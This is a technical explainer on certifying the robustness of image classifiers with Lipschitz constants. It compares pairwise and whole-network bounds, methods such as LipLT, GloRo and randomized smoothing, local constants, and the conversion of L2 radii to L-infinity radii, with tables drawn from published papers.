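In *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023), Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues compared the three denominators in convolutional networks for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). They bounded the constants for each network in two ways, by multiplying layer norms and with their own method, LipLT, which uses the fact that functions such as ReLU never decrease. The table gives averages over all pairs of classes.

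| Data set | Method | L_cj | L_c + L_j | √2 · L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Layer product | 266.08 | 1285.18 | 2759.63 |
| MNIST | LipLT | 64.10 | 212.68 | 419.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Layer product | 93.52 | 131.98 | 139.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipLT | 11.26 | 18.30 | 23.43 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Layer product | 313.62 | 485.62 | 2057.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipLT | 9.46 | 14.77 | 60.37 |

Under LipLT, separate bounds are on average 3.3 times the pairwise bound on MNIST and 1.6 times on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The whole-map denominator is 6.5 times the pairwise bound on MNIST, 2.1 times on CIFAR-10 and 6.4 times on Tiny-ImageNet.

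The bounding method can matter more than the choice of denominator. On CIFAR-10, even √2 · L computed with LipLT is only a quarter of the pairwise bound computed with the layer product. But on MNIST, the pairwise bound from the layer product is smaller than √2 · L from LipLT.

A factor of this size can determine whether a network can be certified at all. For the MNIST network, Fazlyab and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 63.37% at an L2 radius of 1.58, using pairwise constants from LipLT. With the layer product, whose average pairwise constant is about four times larger, they certified barely 1% of the images at that radius. Using L_c + L_j under LipLT raises the average denominator by a factor of 3.3, so it would probably eliminate most of the certificates too. The averages aren't enough to confirm this, because they weight all pairs of classes equally, while a radius depends only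 on the binding pair. In the three-class example, separate bounds increase one denominator by a factor of 5 and the other by 1.6, and the radius falls by a factor of 2.2.

The layer-product rows may also help explain why MNIST and CIFAR-10 differ. In a layer product, the three denominators share every factor except the last layer's, so their ratios depend only on the last weight matrix. If all the rows of that matrix had the same length, the ratio of L_c + L_j to L_cj would correspond to a typical angle between rows of about 24° on MNIST, 90° on CIFAR-10 and 80° on Tiny-ImageNet.

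The ratio of √2 · L to L_c + L_j can be roughly checked by treating the rows as vectors of equal length with the same angle between every pair. Ten such vectors at 24° give a ratio of about 2.15, which matches the measurement on MNIST. For 200 vectors at 80°, the predicted and measured ratios are both 4.2. For CIFAR-10, the predicted ratio is 0.71 but the measured ratio is 1.06, so its rows must be less regular.

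These angles are inferred from averages, not measured directly. If they are about right, most of the whole-map loss on MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet came from shared movement, and subtracting the mean logit would have removed much of it, though the comparison does not include centred logits.

The results date from 2023 and come from three networks trained with an unusual loss, which rewarded large radii computed from pairwise constants. This loss did little to limit movement common to all the logits. Using √2 · L in the loss would limit such movement, and the three denominators might then be closer together.

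### Why the substitutes can't be sharpened without more information

For some classifiers L_c + L_j is far too large, so one might hope for a better formula based on the same two constants. No such formula exists. For any L_c, L_j and margin M, consider the logits

F_c(x) = M − L_c · x₁ and F_j(x) = L_j · x₁,

with all other logits constant and very low. The per-class constants are exactly L_c and L_j, and the margin at the origin is M. As x₁ increases, the lead shrinks at the rate L_c + L_j, and the two classes tie at a distance of M / (L_c + L_j). A formula that promised a larger radius from the same three numbers would be wrong for this classifier.

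The factor √2 also cannot be improved if only the whole map's Lipschitz constant L is known. Suppose F_c falls and F_j rises, each at the rate L/√2. The logit vector then moves at the rate L, the margin shrinks at the rate √2 · L, and the two logits tie at distance M / (√2 · L). For a general output norm s, the same construction works with rates of L / 2^(1/s).

Certifying a larger radius therefore requires information about how the logits change relative to each other. Pairwise Lipschitz constants provide this directly, and centring the logits before computing L provides some of it.

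### The factor 2 in the randomized-smoothing radius

In randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, let p_A be the probability of the most frequent class and p_B that of the runner-up. The standard certified L2 radius is

σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula is a margin divided by a sum of two per-class constants.

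Each class k is assigned the score S_k(x) = Φ⁻¹(p_k(x)), where p_k(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x receives class k. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, the scores rank the classes in the same order as the probabilities. Each score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ.

1. Move x in some direction u. The slope of p_k equals 1/σ times the average of z · I_k over the noise. Here z is the component of the noise along u, in units of σ, and I_k is 1 if the noisy copy receives class k and 0 otherwise.
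2. For a given value of p_k, this average is largest if class k receives exactly the noise values with the largest z. It then equals φ(Φ⁻¹(p_k)), where φ is the normal density. The slope of p_k is therefore at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p_k)) / σ.
3. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p_k is 1 / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_k)). Multiplying the two slopes gives at most 1/σ for the score.

The margin between the two leading classes is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B). Each term has a Lipschitz bound of 1/σ, so the separate bounds add up to 2/σ. Dividing the margin by this sum gives the radius formula, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)). The denominator is the same for every rival class, so the runner-up gives the smallest radius. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, the margin is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and the radius is 0.53.

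The factor 2 can't be reduced here either if only p_A and p_B are known. Suppose the underlying classifier assigns class A to every point with u ≤ s, class B to every point with u ≥ t, and other classes to the points in between, where u is now position along one direction. As the input moves towards B, the score of A falls at rate 1/σ and the score of B rises at the same rate. They tie at the midpoint between s and t, exactly where the certified radius ends. The two scores behave like linear logits at an angle of 180°, the only angle at which separate bounds lose nothing.

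If only p_A is known, the runner-up's probability can be at most 1 − p_A. Because Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A), the margin is at least 2 · Φ⁻¹(p_A), the 2 cancels, and the radius becomes σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). In the numerical example, this gives 0.42 instead of 0.53, because the bound allows the runner-up a probability of 0.2 when its actual probability is 0.1.

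## Computing pairwise constants cheaply

Most classifiers have a linear last layer, and two pairs of classes differ only in that layer. The layers before it therefore need only one constant, which serves all the pairs. A thousand classes have about half a million pairs, and the computation they seem to require is one reason to settle for L_c + L_j or √2 · L.

Write the classifier as F(x) = W · h(x) + b. Here h is everything before the last layer, its outputs are called features, and w_k is row k of W. The difference of two logits is then

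F_c(x) − F_j(x) = ⟨w_c − w_j, h(x)⟩ + b_c − b_j.

Between two inputs x and x′ the biases cancel. If L_h is a Lipschitz constant of h in the L2 norm, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the change in this difference to

‖w_c − w_j‖₂ · ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ · L_h · ‖x − x′‖₂,

and therefore

L_cj ≤ ‖w_c − w_j‖₂ · L_h.

The simplest L_h is the product of the spectral norms of the earlier layers, provided the software does not underestimate any of them. Tsuzuku and colleagues treated the last layer separately in 2018. The row distance ‖w_c − w_j‖ never exceeds its substitutes, ‖w_c‖ + ‖w_j‖ and √2 · ‖W‖, so with the same L_h it never gives a larger denominator.

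### The table of row distances

Suppose h has two features and L_h = 1, and the last layer's rows are (1, 0) for "cat", (0.8, 0.6) for "dog", (0, 1) for "ship" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "truck". The pairwise constants are the distances between these rows.

| | Cat | Dog | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.632 | 1.414 | 1.789 |
| Dog | 0.632 | 0 | 0.894 | 1.414 |
| Ship | 1.414 | 0.894 | 0 | 0.632 |
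| Truck | 1.789 | 1.414 | 0.632 | 0 |

Let the bias be −0.8 for "dog" and 0 for the others, and take an input with features (2, 0.5). The logits are 2.0, 1.1, 0.5 and −0.8, so the prediction is "cat". Certifying it requires only the first row of the table, because the radius depends on how fast the margin between "cat" and each other class can shrink, not on how the margins among the other classes change.

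- Dog: 0.9 / 0.632 = 1.42
- Ship: 1.5 / 1.414 = 1.06
- Truck: 2.8 / 1.789 = 1.57

The certified radius is 1.06, and "ship" is the binding class although "dog" is the runner-up. Every row of the matrix has length 1, so L_c + L_j is 2 for each pair. The matrix's spectral norm is √2, so √2 · L is also 2. Using either bound in place of the pairwise constants would give a radius of 0.45. If L_h were 3 instead of 1, all the constants would triple and all the radii would shrink to a third.

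The size of the full table grows with the square of the number of classes. These figures are based on 512 features and four bytes per number.

| Classes | Distinct pairs | Multiplications | Storage for the full table | Entries needed for one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 23,000 | 400 bytes | 9 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 10 million | 160 kilobytes | 199 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 256 million | 4 megabytes | 999 |

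Even for 1,000 classes, computing the whole table takes about as much work as running the last layer on 500 inputs, and it only has to be done once per trained network. To certify a single input, one can skip the table and compute the 999 distances directly, which takes about as much work as one more pass through the last layer.

### Which constant GloRo uses

GloRo is the method of Leino and colleagues that adds an output for predictions the network cannot certify. The main text computes this output from L_c + L_j. Appendix A.2 uses the pairwise constant L_cj instead, under the name margin Lipschitz constant, and the added output becomes

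max over j ≠ c of F_j(x) + L_cj · ε,

and the network certifies its prediction if F_c(x) is larger. Rearranged, that is the condition M_j(x) > L_cj · ε for every rival.

In the four-class example with ε = 1, the rivals' values are 1.1 + 0.632 = 1.73, 0.5 + 1.414 = 1.91 and −0.8 + 1.789 = 0.99. All three are below 2.0, so the appendix version certifies "cat". The main-text version does not, because it gives "dog" a value of 1.1 + 2 = 3.1, which is above 2.0.

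Later descriptions of GloRo disagree about its constant. Fazlyab and colleagues attribute L_c + L_j to it, which matches the main text. Elsewhere they cite GloRo together with Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues' method, for both substitutes, so a reader could easily conclude that GloRo uses √2 · L, although neither version does. Leino and colleagues attribute the √2 to Lipschitz-margin training, which adds √2 · L · ε to every logit except the true class's, and they present GloRo's single extra output as a difference between the methods.

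It is harder to tell which version produced GloRo's published accuracies, because the paper does not state it. The section on implementation bounds the constant of a single logit by a product of spectral norms, which suggests separate bounds. But the main text recommends the margin constant for use "in practice", and the tightness experiments search for the steepest logit difference rather than the steepest single logit. On MNIST, the steepest difference found was 83% of the upper bound. If that bound had been L_c + L_j, with rows of equal length, some pair of rows would have to be more than 110° apart. This is possible for one pair among ten classes, so the 83% figure is evidence for the margin constant but not proof. Anyone reproducing the accuracies should check the released code.

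### Normalizing the rows of the last layer

Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks usually constrain the last layer as well, requiring its rows to be orthonormal, so the distance between any two rows is √2. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, argue that this hampers training when there are many classes. Because a row's length is fixed, its logit can only be raised by turning the row. Each row must stay orthogonal to all the others (99 of them when there are 100 classes), so when one row turns, the others must turn too and lose some of the learned information about their own classes.

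They therefore require only the earlier layers to be 1-Lipschitz and certify with the row distances:

r(x) = min over j ≠ c of M_j(x) / ‖w_c − w_j‖₂.

When they left W entirely free, its rows often grew long and the certificates were smaller. The likely reason is that training could reduce its loss by lengthening the rows instead of moving the features of different classes apart. The length alone can't explain the smaller certificates, because scaling the logits leaves every radius unchanged. Their remedy, last-layer normalization, divides each row by its length before computing the logits. The rows then have length 1 but can point in any direction, as in the four-class example, where the rows could not all be at right angles in two dimensions.

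Distances between normalized rows can range from 0 to 2, but the typical denominator can hardly exceed its value for rows at right angles. The squared distances between K rows of length 1 average at most 2K/(K − 1). For 100 classes, the root-mean-square distance is therefore at most 1.421, compared with 1.414 for rows at right angles. Rows for similar classes can point in similar directions, which makes the denominator smaller, but the margins between those classes also tend to shrink.

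On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the change raised the LipConvnet-15 network's certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14) by 4.71 percentage points and its accuracy on unaltered images by 4.80 points. Singla and colleagues report gains of more than 4 and 3 points, respectively, across several 1-Lipschitz architectures. If the rows are already at right angles, the new formula gives the same radius as the old one, so the improvement must come from the networks that training can now find rather than from a sharper certificate for the same network.

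### Bounding the difference through the whole network

The last-layer method assumes that the features change fastest in the direction w_c − w_j. For example, suppose a network maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 3x₂), applies ReLU, and has w_c − w_j = (1, 0). The difference between the two logits is ReLU(x₁) plus a constant, so the smallest L_cj is 1. But the last-layer method gives 1 × 3 = 3, because L_h is 3 due to the second feature, which doesn't affect this difference.

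LipLT, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, recovers part of this loss by splitting each ReLU into a linear half and a remainder:

ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The linear half merges with the matrices on either side, so their directions can cancel or miss each other as they do in the real network. The remainder has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 and still gets the worst-case treatment. Let V be the first weight matrix and w the row difference. The bound is then

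½ · ‖wᵀV‖ + ½ · ‖w‖ · ‖V‖ = ½ · 1 + ½ · 3 = 2.

In a deeper network, the same split applies at every ReLU. Let B_k bound how fast the values leaving weight matrix W_k can change. The first three bounds are

- B₀ = ‖W₀‖
- B₁ = ½‖W₁W₀‖ + ½‖W₁‖B₀
- B₂ = ¼‖W₂W₁W₀‖ + ¼‖W₂W₁‖B₀ + ½‖W₂‖B₁

and so on. Fazlyab and colleagues prove that the result never exceeds the product of the layer norms. To get a pairwise constant, they replace the last weight matrix with the single row w_c − w_j. All the earlier B_k stay the same for every pair.

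Running LipLT through to the logit difference can at best halve the constant that the last-layer method gives with L_h = B, where B is the bound for everything before the last layer. That method gives ‖w_c − w_j‖ · B, and the formula for LipLT's final step always includes the term ½ · ‖w_c − w_j‖ · B. The rest of LipLT's advantage comes from a smaller L_h, which the last-layer method can use too. On CIFAR-10, LipLT's average pairwise constant was about an eighth of the layer product's, so at least a factor of 4 must have come from the layers before the last.

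### What LipLT costs

The layer product requires one norm per weight matrix, while LipLT requires the norm of every unbroken run of matrices. For the eight-layer network used on CIFAR-10, that makes 36 norms instead of 8. The software computes each norm by power iteration, which sends a vector forwards and backwards through the run of layers several times instead of multiplying the matrices together, so longer runs take more computation. Counted in layers traversed, the 36 norms take 120 units of work, compared with 8 for the layer product. (The closed formula printed in the paper gives 160, but the sum it comes from gives 120.) On a GPU, many of these passes run in parallel, and the measured time grew only linearly as the network's depth increased from 9 to 15 layers.

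The pairs require separate computation. Each row difference passes backward once through all the layers, without power iteration, and the length of the vector after each layer is one of the norms in the formula. With eight layers, ten classes take 45 × 8 = 360 layer passes, 200 classes take 159,200, and 1,000 classes take about 4 million. The weights change at every training step, so all of this has to be repeated each time.

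Fazlyab and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise bounds can require too much computation to use in training when networks are very deep or have many classes. They ran into this limitation on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, so they used LipLT up to the penultimate layer and row distances for the last layer. They list L_c + L_j and √2 · L as other fallbacks.

They also suggest computing constants only for the classes present in each training batch. A batch with 128 different labels has 8,128 pairs, compared with 19,900 for all 200 classes. But an image's radius also depends on rival classes that are absent from the batch. Including them raises the number of pairs to 17,344, so most of the saving comes from leaving out rivals. That may be acceptable during training, but a certificate is valid only if it accounts for every rival class.

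After training, the sweeps can take much less computation than in the published algorithm. A backward sweep is linear, so the result for w_c − w_j is the result for w_c minus the result for w_j. A thousand sweeps, one per class, can therefore replace 499,500, one per pair of classes. Each layer then needs one table of row distances, which takes memory and arithmetic but no further passes through the network.

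### Choosing a constant

The choice depends mostly on the architecture and on how often the constants have to be recomputed.

| Classifier | In training | At test time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier layers 1-Lipschitz by construction | Row distances, L_h = 1 | The same |
| ReLU network, around 10 classes | LipLT for every pair | The same |
| ReLU network, hundreds of classes or more | Row distances, L_h from LipLT | LipLT for every pair, if the one-off cost is acceptable |
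| Activations that LipLT does not cover | Row distances, L_h from the layer product | The same |
| No linear last layer | √2 · L or L_c + L_j | The smaller of the two for each pair |

LipLT does not tighten the bound for a network whose earlier layers preserve all lengths, since the norm of a product of such matrices equals the product of their norms. It also requires activations that act on each value separately, with slopes between known limits. This excludes MinMax, an activation that sorts values in pairs and is common to GloRo and many 1-Lipschitz networks. LipLT's efficient implementation works only for the L2 norm.

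For training, the method of bounding the layers seems to matter more than the choice between L_cj and √2 · L. Fazlyab and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture with each combination and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255.

| Constant used in training | With LipLT | With the layer product |
|---|---|---|
| L_cj | 64.16% | 54.68% |
| √2 · L | 63.19% | 53.81% |
| L_c + L_j | 56.47% | 50.33% |

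Replacing pairwise constants with √2 · L lost about 1 point, whereas replacing LipLT with the layer product lost more than 9. The poor result for L_c + L_j is surprising, because that sum was on average smaller than √2 · L in the finished CIFAR-10 network. Each figure comes from a single random seed, so the ranking of the two substitutes is uncertain. If pairwise constants are too slow for training, √2 · L is the safer substitute on this evidence. The finished network can still be certified with row distances, because a certificate depends only on the final weights.

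## Using a constant that holds only near the input

The constants so far bound the slope over the whole input space, but a certificate of radius 0.1 depends only on slopes within 0.1 of the input. Let L_cj(R) be a Lipschitz constant of F_c − F_j that holds within distance R of x. This local constant never has to exceed the global one and can be much smaller, but it can certify a radius of at most R because it doesn't bound the slope farther out.

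### The cap at R

Suppose a change δ of length at most R makes the logits of classes j and c equal. The straight line from x to x + δ stays within distance R of x, so the argument for global constants applies with L_cj(R), and δ has length at least M_j(x) / L_cj(R). Every tie with class j is therefore at least min(R, M_j(x) / L_cj(R)) away from x.

This argument works for any R, so we can pick the R that gives the largest radius. The result is Theorem 2.1 of Hein and Andriushchenko:

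r(x) = max over R > 0 of min{ min over j ≠ c of M_j(x) / L_cj(R), R }.

With a global constant, R can be as large as we like, and only the familiar quotient remains.

For example, a single rival class might have a margin of 3 and a local constant of L(R) = 1 + R, which levels off at a global value of 6.

| R | L(R) | 3 / L(R) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
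| 1.30 | 2.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best R solves R(1 + R) = 3, which gives about 1.30. The global constant gives only 0.5.

Someone who used R = 0.5 and forgot the cap would report a radius of 2.0, which is unsupported because the constant 1.5 holds only up to a distance of 0.5. The reported radius can also be too large. For example, if the lead falls at a rate of 1 + t at distance t from x, the local constants are exactly 1 + R, and the lead reaches zero at a distance of 1.65.

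The theorem certifies 1.30 here rather than 1.65 because it applies the steepest slope in the ball to the whole path. Using constants for several radii recovers part of the difference. The constants for R = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 are 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5, so the lead can shrink by at most 0.75 over the first half unit, 1.0 over the second and 1.25 over the third. These losses add up to 3, which is the full lead, so no tie is closer to the input than 1.5.

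### Searching for the best R

Let q(R) be the smallest quotient M_j(x) / L_cj(R) among the rivals. A larger ball contains more points, so the smallest valid constants can only grow with R, and q(R) can only fall. The best R is where q(R) and R meet. Whatever R we try, the meeting point lies between R and q(R), which gives a quick search:

1. Start with the interval from 0 to an upper limit, such as the smallest quotient of margin to slope at x itself.
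2. Compute the constants for the midpoint R. The smaller of R and q(R) is a certified radius, so keep it if it is the largest yet.
3. Cut the interval down to the part between R and q(R), and repeat until it is short enough.

In the example, the slope at x is 1, so the interval is [0, 3]. The first midpoint, 1.5, certifies a radius of 1.2 and narrows the interval to [1.2, 1.5]. The next two midpoints, 1.35 and 1.313, certify radii of 1.277 and 1.297. Each certified radius is valid, so the search can stop at any time.

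Hein and Andriushchenko also used a binary search. They describe their bound on the local constant as decreasing in R, but their formula correctly increases with R.

Certified accuracy at a fixed ε needs no search, only the usual check of each margin with the constants for R = ε.

### Where the smaller constant comes from

*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that finding the smallest local constant exactly is NP-complete. Luo and colleagues report that mixed-integer programming can compute it for small ReLU networks. Larger networks need upper bounds, many of which rely on the fact that some units cannot change near x.

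The earlier network maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, 3x₂) and applies ReLU. If the lead is the first feature minus the second, it equals 1 at the input (1, −1). The global last-layer bound is √2 · 3 = 4.24, which certifies a radius of 1/4.24 = 0.24. But the second unit receives −3 at this input, and ReLU keeps its output at zero as long as the input moves by no more than 1. Within that distance, we can delete the unit from both weight matrices. This lowers the constant to 1 and raises the certified radius to 1, the true distance to the decision boundary.

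Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), apply this idea to deep networks. They use interval bounds to find the range of values each unit can receive within distance ε of x. If a ReLU unit can receive only negative values, they delete its row from the preceding weight matrix and its column from the next one. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the norms of the reduced matrices never exceeds the global product.

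They multiply this local whole-map constant by √2, but row distances would work with a local constant for the features too.

### Do global constants mislead?

Hein and Andriushchenko argue that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them. Its global Lipschitz constant is then determined only by the sharp changes. Suppose the lead depends on a single coordinate x, equals 1 above 0.05 and −1 below −0.05, and is linear with slope 20 in between. At x = 1, which is a distance of 1 from the decision boundary, the global constant gives a certified radius of 1/20 = 0.05. The lead is flat within 0.95 of this input, so a local constant gives a certified radius of 0.95.

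They measured the effect in networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For each test image, they divided the radius from the global constant by the radius from local constants. The table gives the average ratio for four kinds of regularization, a way of restraining a network during training.

| Regularization | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Weight decay | 0.68 | 0.24 |
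| Cross-Lipschitz (their own) | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Hein and Andriushchenko state that local constants are up to 8 times smaller than global ones, which corresponds to the lowest ratio, 0.13. In the ordinary MNIST network, local constants enlarged the radius by less than half. They nevertheless expected global constants to be too coarse for deep networks.

Leino and colleagues answer that one can train a different network. In the one-dimensional example, the lead g(x) = x gives the same prediction as the original at every input. Its Lipschitz constant is 1 everywhere, so at x = 1 the global method certifies the full distance of 1 to the decision boundary.

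Their Theorem 3 generalizes this. Suppose local constants certify a two-class classifier at radius ε on every point of a finite set S. Then a classifier constructed in the proof makes the same predictions on S, and a global constant certifies it at radius ε on every point of S.

1. Two points of S with different predictions are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and would need both predictions.
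2. Give every possible input the label of the nearest point in S, and let d(x) be the distance from x to the boundary between the two labels. A point on this boundary is equally far from two points of S with different labels, and no other point of S is closer. Those two are more than 2ε apart, so the boundary is more than ε away from every point of S.
3. Let the lead be d(x)/ε on one side of the boundary and −d(x)/ε on the other. It changes by at most 1/ε per unit of distance, so 1/ε is a global constant. At each point of S the lead is larger than 1 in size, and dividing by 1/ε gives a radius larger than ε.

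With more than two classes, the logit of the nearest point's class is d(x)/ε and the other logits are zero. This version depends on pairwise constants, because using L_c + L_j instead would give 2/ε and halve every radius.

The theorem requires the new classifier to match the old one only on S, and a nearest-neighbour boundary may predict poorly on other images. Leino and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a suitable network. Even if it does, the computed upper bound on the global constant may be far above the smallest valid constant. For a network that is already trained, Hein and Andriushchenko's argument still holds, and local constants can only improve the certified radius.

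To see how far GloRo training can close the gap, Leino and colleagues compared the global upper bound with the steepest local slope an optimizer could find, averaged over 100 test points.

| Data set | Training | Global upper bound | Steepest local slope found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 54,000 | 17.1 |
| MNIST | GloRo | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 12 million | 96.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | GloRo | 15.8 | 3.7 |
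| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 22 million | 40.7 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | GloRo | 12.5 | 0.8 |

GloRo shrinks the ratio from thousands or more to about 3 on MNIST, 4 on CIFAR-10 and 16 on Tiny-ImageNet. Local constants could still enlarge the radii of these networks, though probably by less than these factors, because the optimizer may miss the steepest slope.

### Training with local constants

Huang and colleagues tested whether local Lipschitz constants help when training can adapt to them. They clipped each ReLU at a learned upper threshold, so a unit's output can be constant at either end of its range. They also added a loss term that rewards constant outputs. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 36/255 for networks with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. BCP is an earlier training method that combines a global Lipschitz constant with interval bounds.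 MaxMin is another name for the MinMax activation.

| Activation | Earlier method | Same or similar network with local constants |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | GloRo: 49.3% | GloRo loss: 51.3% |
| ReLU | BCP: 51.3% | BCP loss: 54.3% |
| MaxMin | GloRo: 58.4% | BCP loss: 60.7% |

The last row has the best result, but its two networks differ in their loss as well as their constants. Where the loss is the same, the gain is 2 or 3 points, and clipping the activations may account for part of that.

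The choice of activation matters more. Replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised GloRo from 49.3% to 58.4% and the local method with the BCP loss from 54.3% to 60.7%. A comparison across activations can therefore favour either method, because whichever one uses MaxMin scores higher here. On MNIST at a radius of 1.58, GloRo reached 50.1% with ReLU and 62.8% with MaxMin, while the local method reached 55.8% with ReLU.

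Even the comparison with the same activation and a GloRo loss is less clear than it looks. Leino and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with a loss that weighs accuracy and robustness separately, and it reached 51.0%, compared with 51.3% for the network with local constants. The network with local constants was far more accurate on unaltered images, though, at 76.4% compared with 67.9%.

Local constants raised certified accuracy more in a network trained with them. Applying them to a finished BCP network raised its certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Huang and colleagues trained a ReLU network with local constants and the BCP loss, and it learned to keep the outputs of the right units fixed. Its certified accuracy was 51.0% with the global constant and 54.3% with local constants.

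Fazlyab and colleagues later reached 64.16% at this radius with LipLT's global constants, higher than any of these results, although their loss was also different.

### Local bounds since 2025

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes local constants by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization. The method works through the network layer by layer, narrowing the range of slopes that each activation can have near the input. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers, trained to have small gradients, the mean certified radius was 6.14 times the one from the layer product. Part of this factor must come from the better bounding method, since the comparison uses a different method for the global constant.

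Xu and Sivaranjani's local bounds for a synthetic 30-layer network approached 0.0015, the length of the gradient at the centre, as the ball shrank. The layer product was about 31 billion. The advantage of local bounds fades for large balls, and Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods in that case because those methods need less computation.

They leave training with these bounds to future work. ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, still constrain the global constant during training. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports local estimates far below the layer product, especially for the deep network ResNet-110. Estimates cannot certify robustness, however, and the paper calls for rigorous local bounds. None of these papers repeats Huang and colleagues' comparison using current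 training methods.

### The cost for each input

Unlike a global constant, a local one must be recomputed for every input and for every radius R tried in a search. Leino and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds with GloRo, which uses a global constant. BCP, which computes bounds around each image, took 5.8 seconds and used about ten times as much memory per image.

The method of Huang and colleagues also needs a separate power iteration for each image and layer. In one layer of their CIFAR-10 network, this took 137 iterations on average to converge. During training they saved the last vector for every image and layer and started the next run from it, so two iterations were enough. Starting from random vectors avoided the storage, but certified accuracy was only 0.5% with two iterations and 51.6% with ten, compared with 54.3% for the saved vectors.

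Measuring certified accuracy does not require computing a local constant for most images. In that network, the global constant certified 51.0% of the test images, and another 35.2% were misclassified before or after an attack. Only the remaining 13.8%, or 1,380 images, needed local constants, which certified about 330 of them.

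## Converting between L2 and L-infinity guarantees

Most of the radii so far limit the Euclidean (L2) length of a change to the input. Many benchmarks instead limit how much any single pixel value may change, which requires an L-infinity radius. A guarantee in one norm always implies a guarantee in the other, but converting from L2 to L-infinity divides the radius by the square root of the number of input coordinates, about 55 for CIFAR-10.

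### The conversion in both directions

Let m be the largest absolute value among the d coordinates of a change δ. The sum of the squared coordinates is at least m², because it includes that coordinate, and at most d · m², because no coordinate is larger. Taking square roots gives

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

For d-dimensional inputs, a certified L2 radius of r gives an L-infinity radius of r/√d, because every change with an L-infinity norm of at most r/√d has an L2 norm of at most r. Conversely, a certified L-infinity radius of r gives an L2 radius of r, because every change with an L2 norm of at most r has an L-infinity norm of at most r.

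Neither conversion can give a larger radius if we know only the original one. The decision boundary might touch the L2 ball of radius r where every coordinate has changed by r/√d, or touch the L-infinity cube of radius r at the center of a face, where only one coordinate has changed, by r. Converting a radius to the other norm and back divides it by √d, so it is best to store the original.

The next table shows √d for common image sizes, counting each colour channel of each pixel as a coordinate. One grey level, the smallest step in an 8-bit image, is 1/255 when pixels are scaled from 0 to 1.

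| Data set | d | √d | L-infinity radius from an L2 radius of 1, in grey levels | L2 radius needed for one grey level in L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28 | 9.1 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 12,288 | 110.9 | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet at 224×224 | 150,528 | 388 | 0.66 | 1.52 |

On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 radius is 36/255. This is large enough to cover an image with 1,296 of its 3,072 values raised by one grey level each, or with a single value raised by 36 levels. Dividing by √3072 ≈ 55.4 gives an L-infinity radius of only 0.65/255. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least one level in some value, so the converted guarantee covers no 8-bit image except the original.

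The usual L-infinity radii on CIFAR-10 are 2/255 and 8/255. Certifying them through an L2 guarantee requires L2 radii of 0.43 and 1.74, about 3 and 12 times the usual L2 radius of 36/255.

### Where 1.58 and 36/255 come from

The standard L2 radii for MNIST and CIFAR-10 are themselves conversions of L-infinity radii. Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, worked mainly with L-infinity changes of 0.1 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. For an appendix on L2 changes, they chose the radius at which the L2 ball has about the same volume as the L-infinity cube, using the approximation

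ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞.

For MNIST, this gives 15.8 × 0.1 = 1.58. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, it gives 62.5/255, but the published value is 36/255. The published value fits d = 1,024, the number of pixels in a 32×32 image, ignoring the three colour channels. Wong and colleagues don't explain this, so it may be an oversight. Later papers, including those on GloRo, BCP and LipLT, kept the 36/255 radius.

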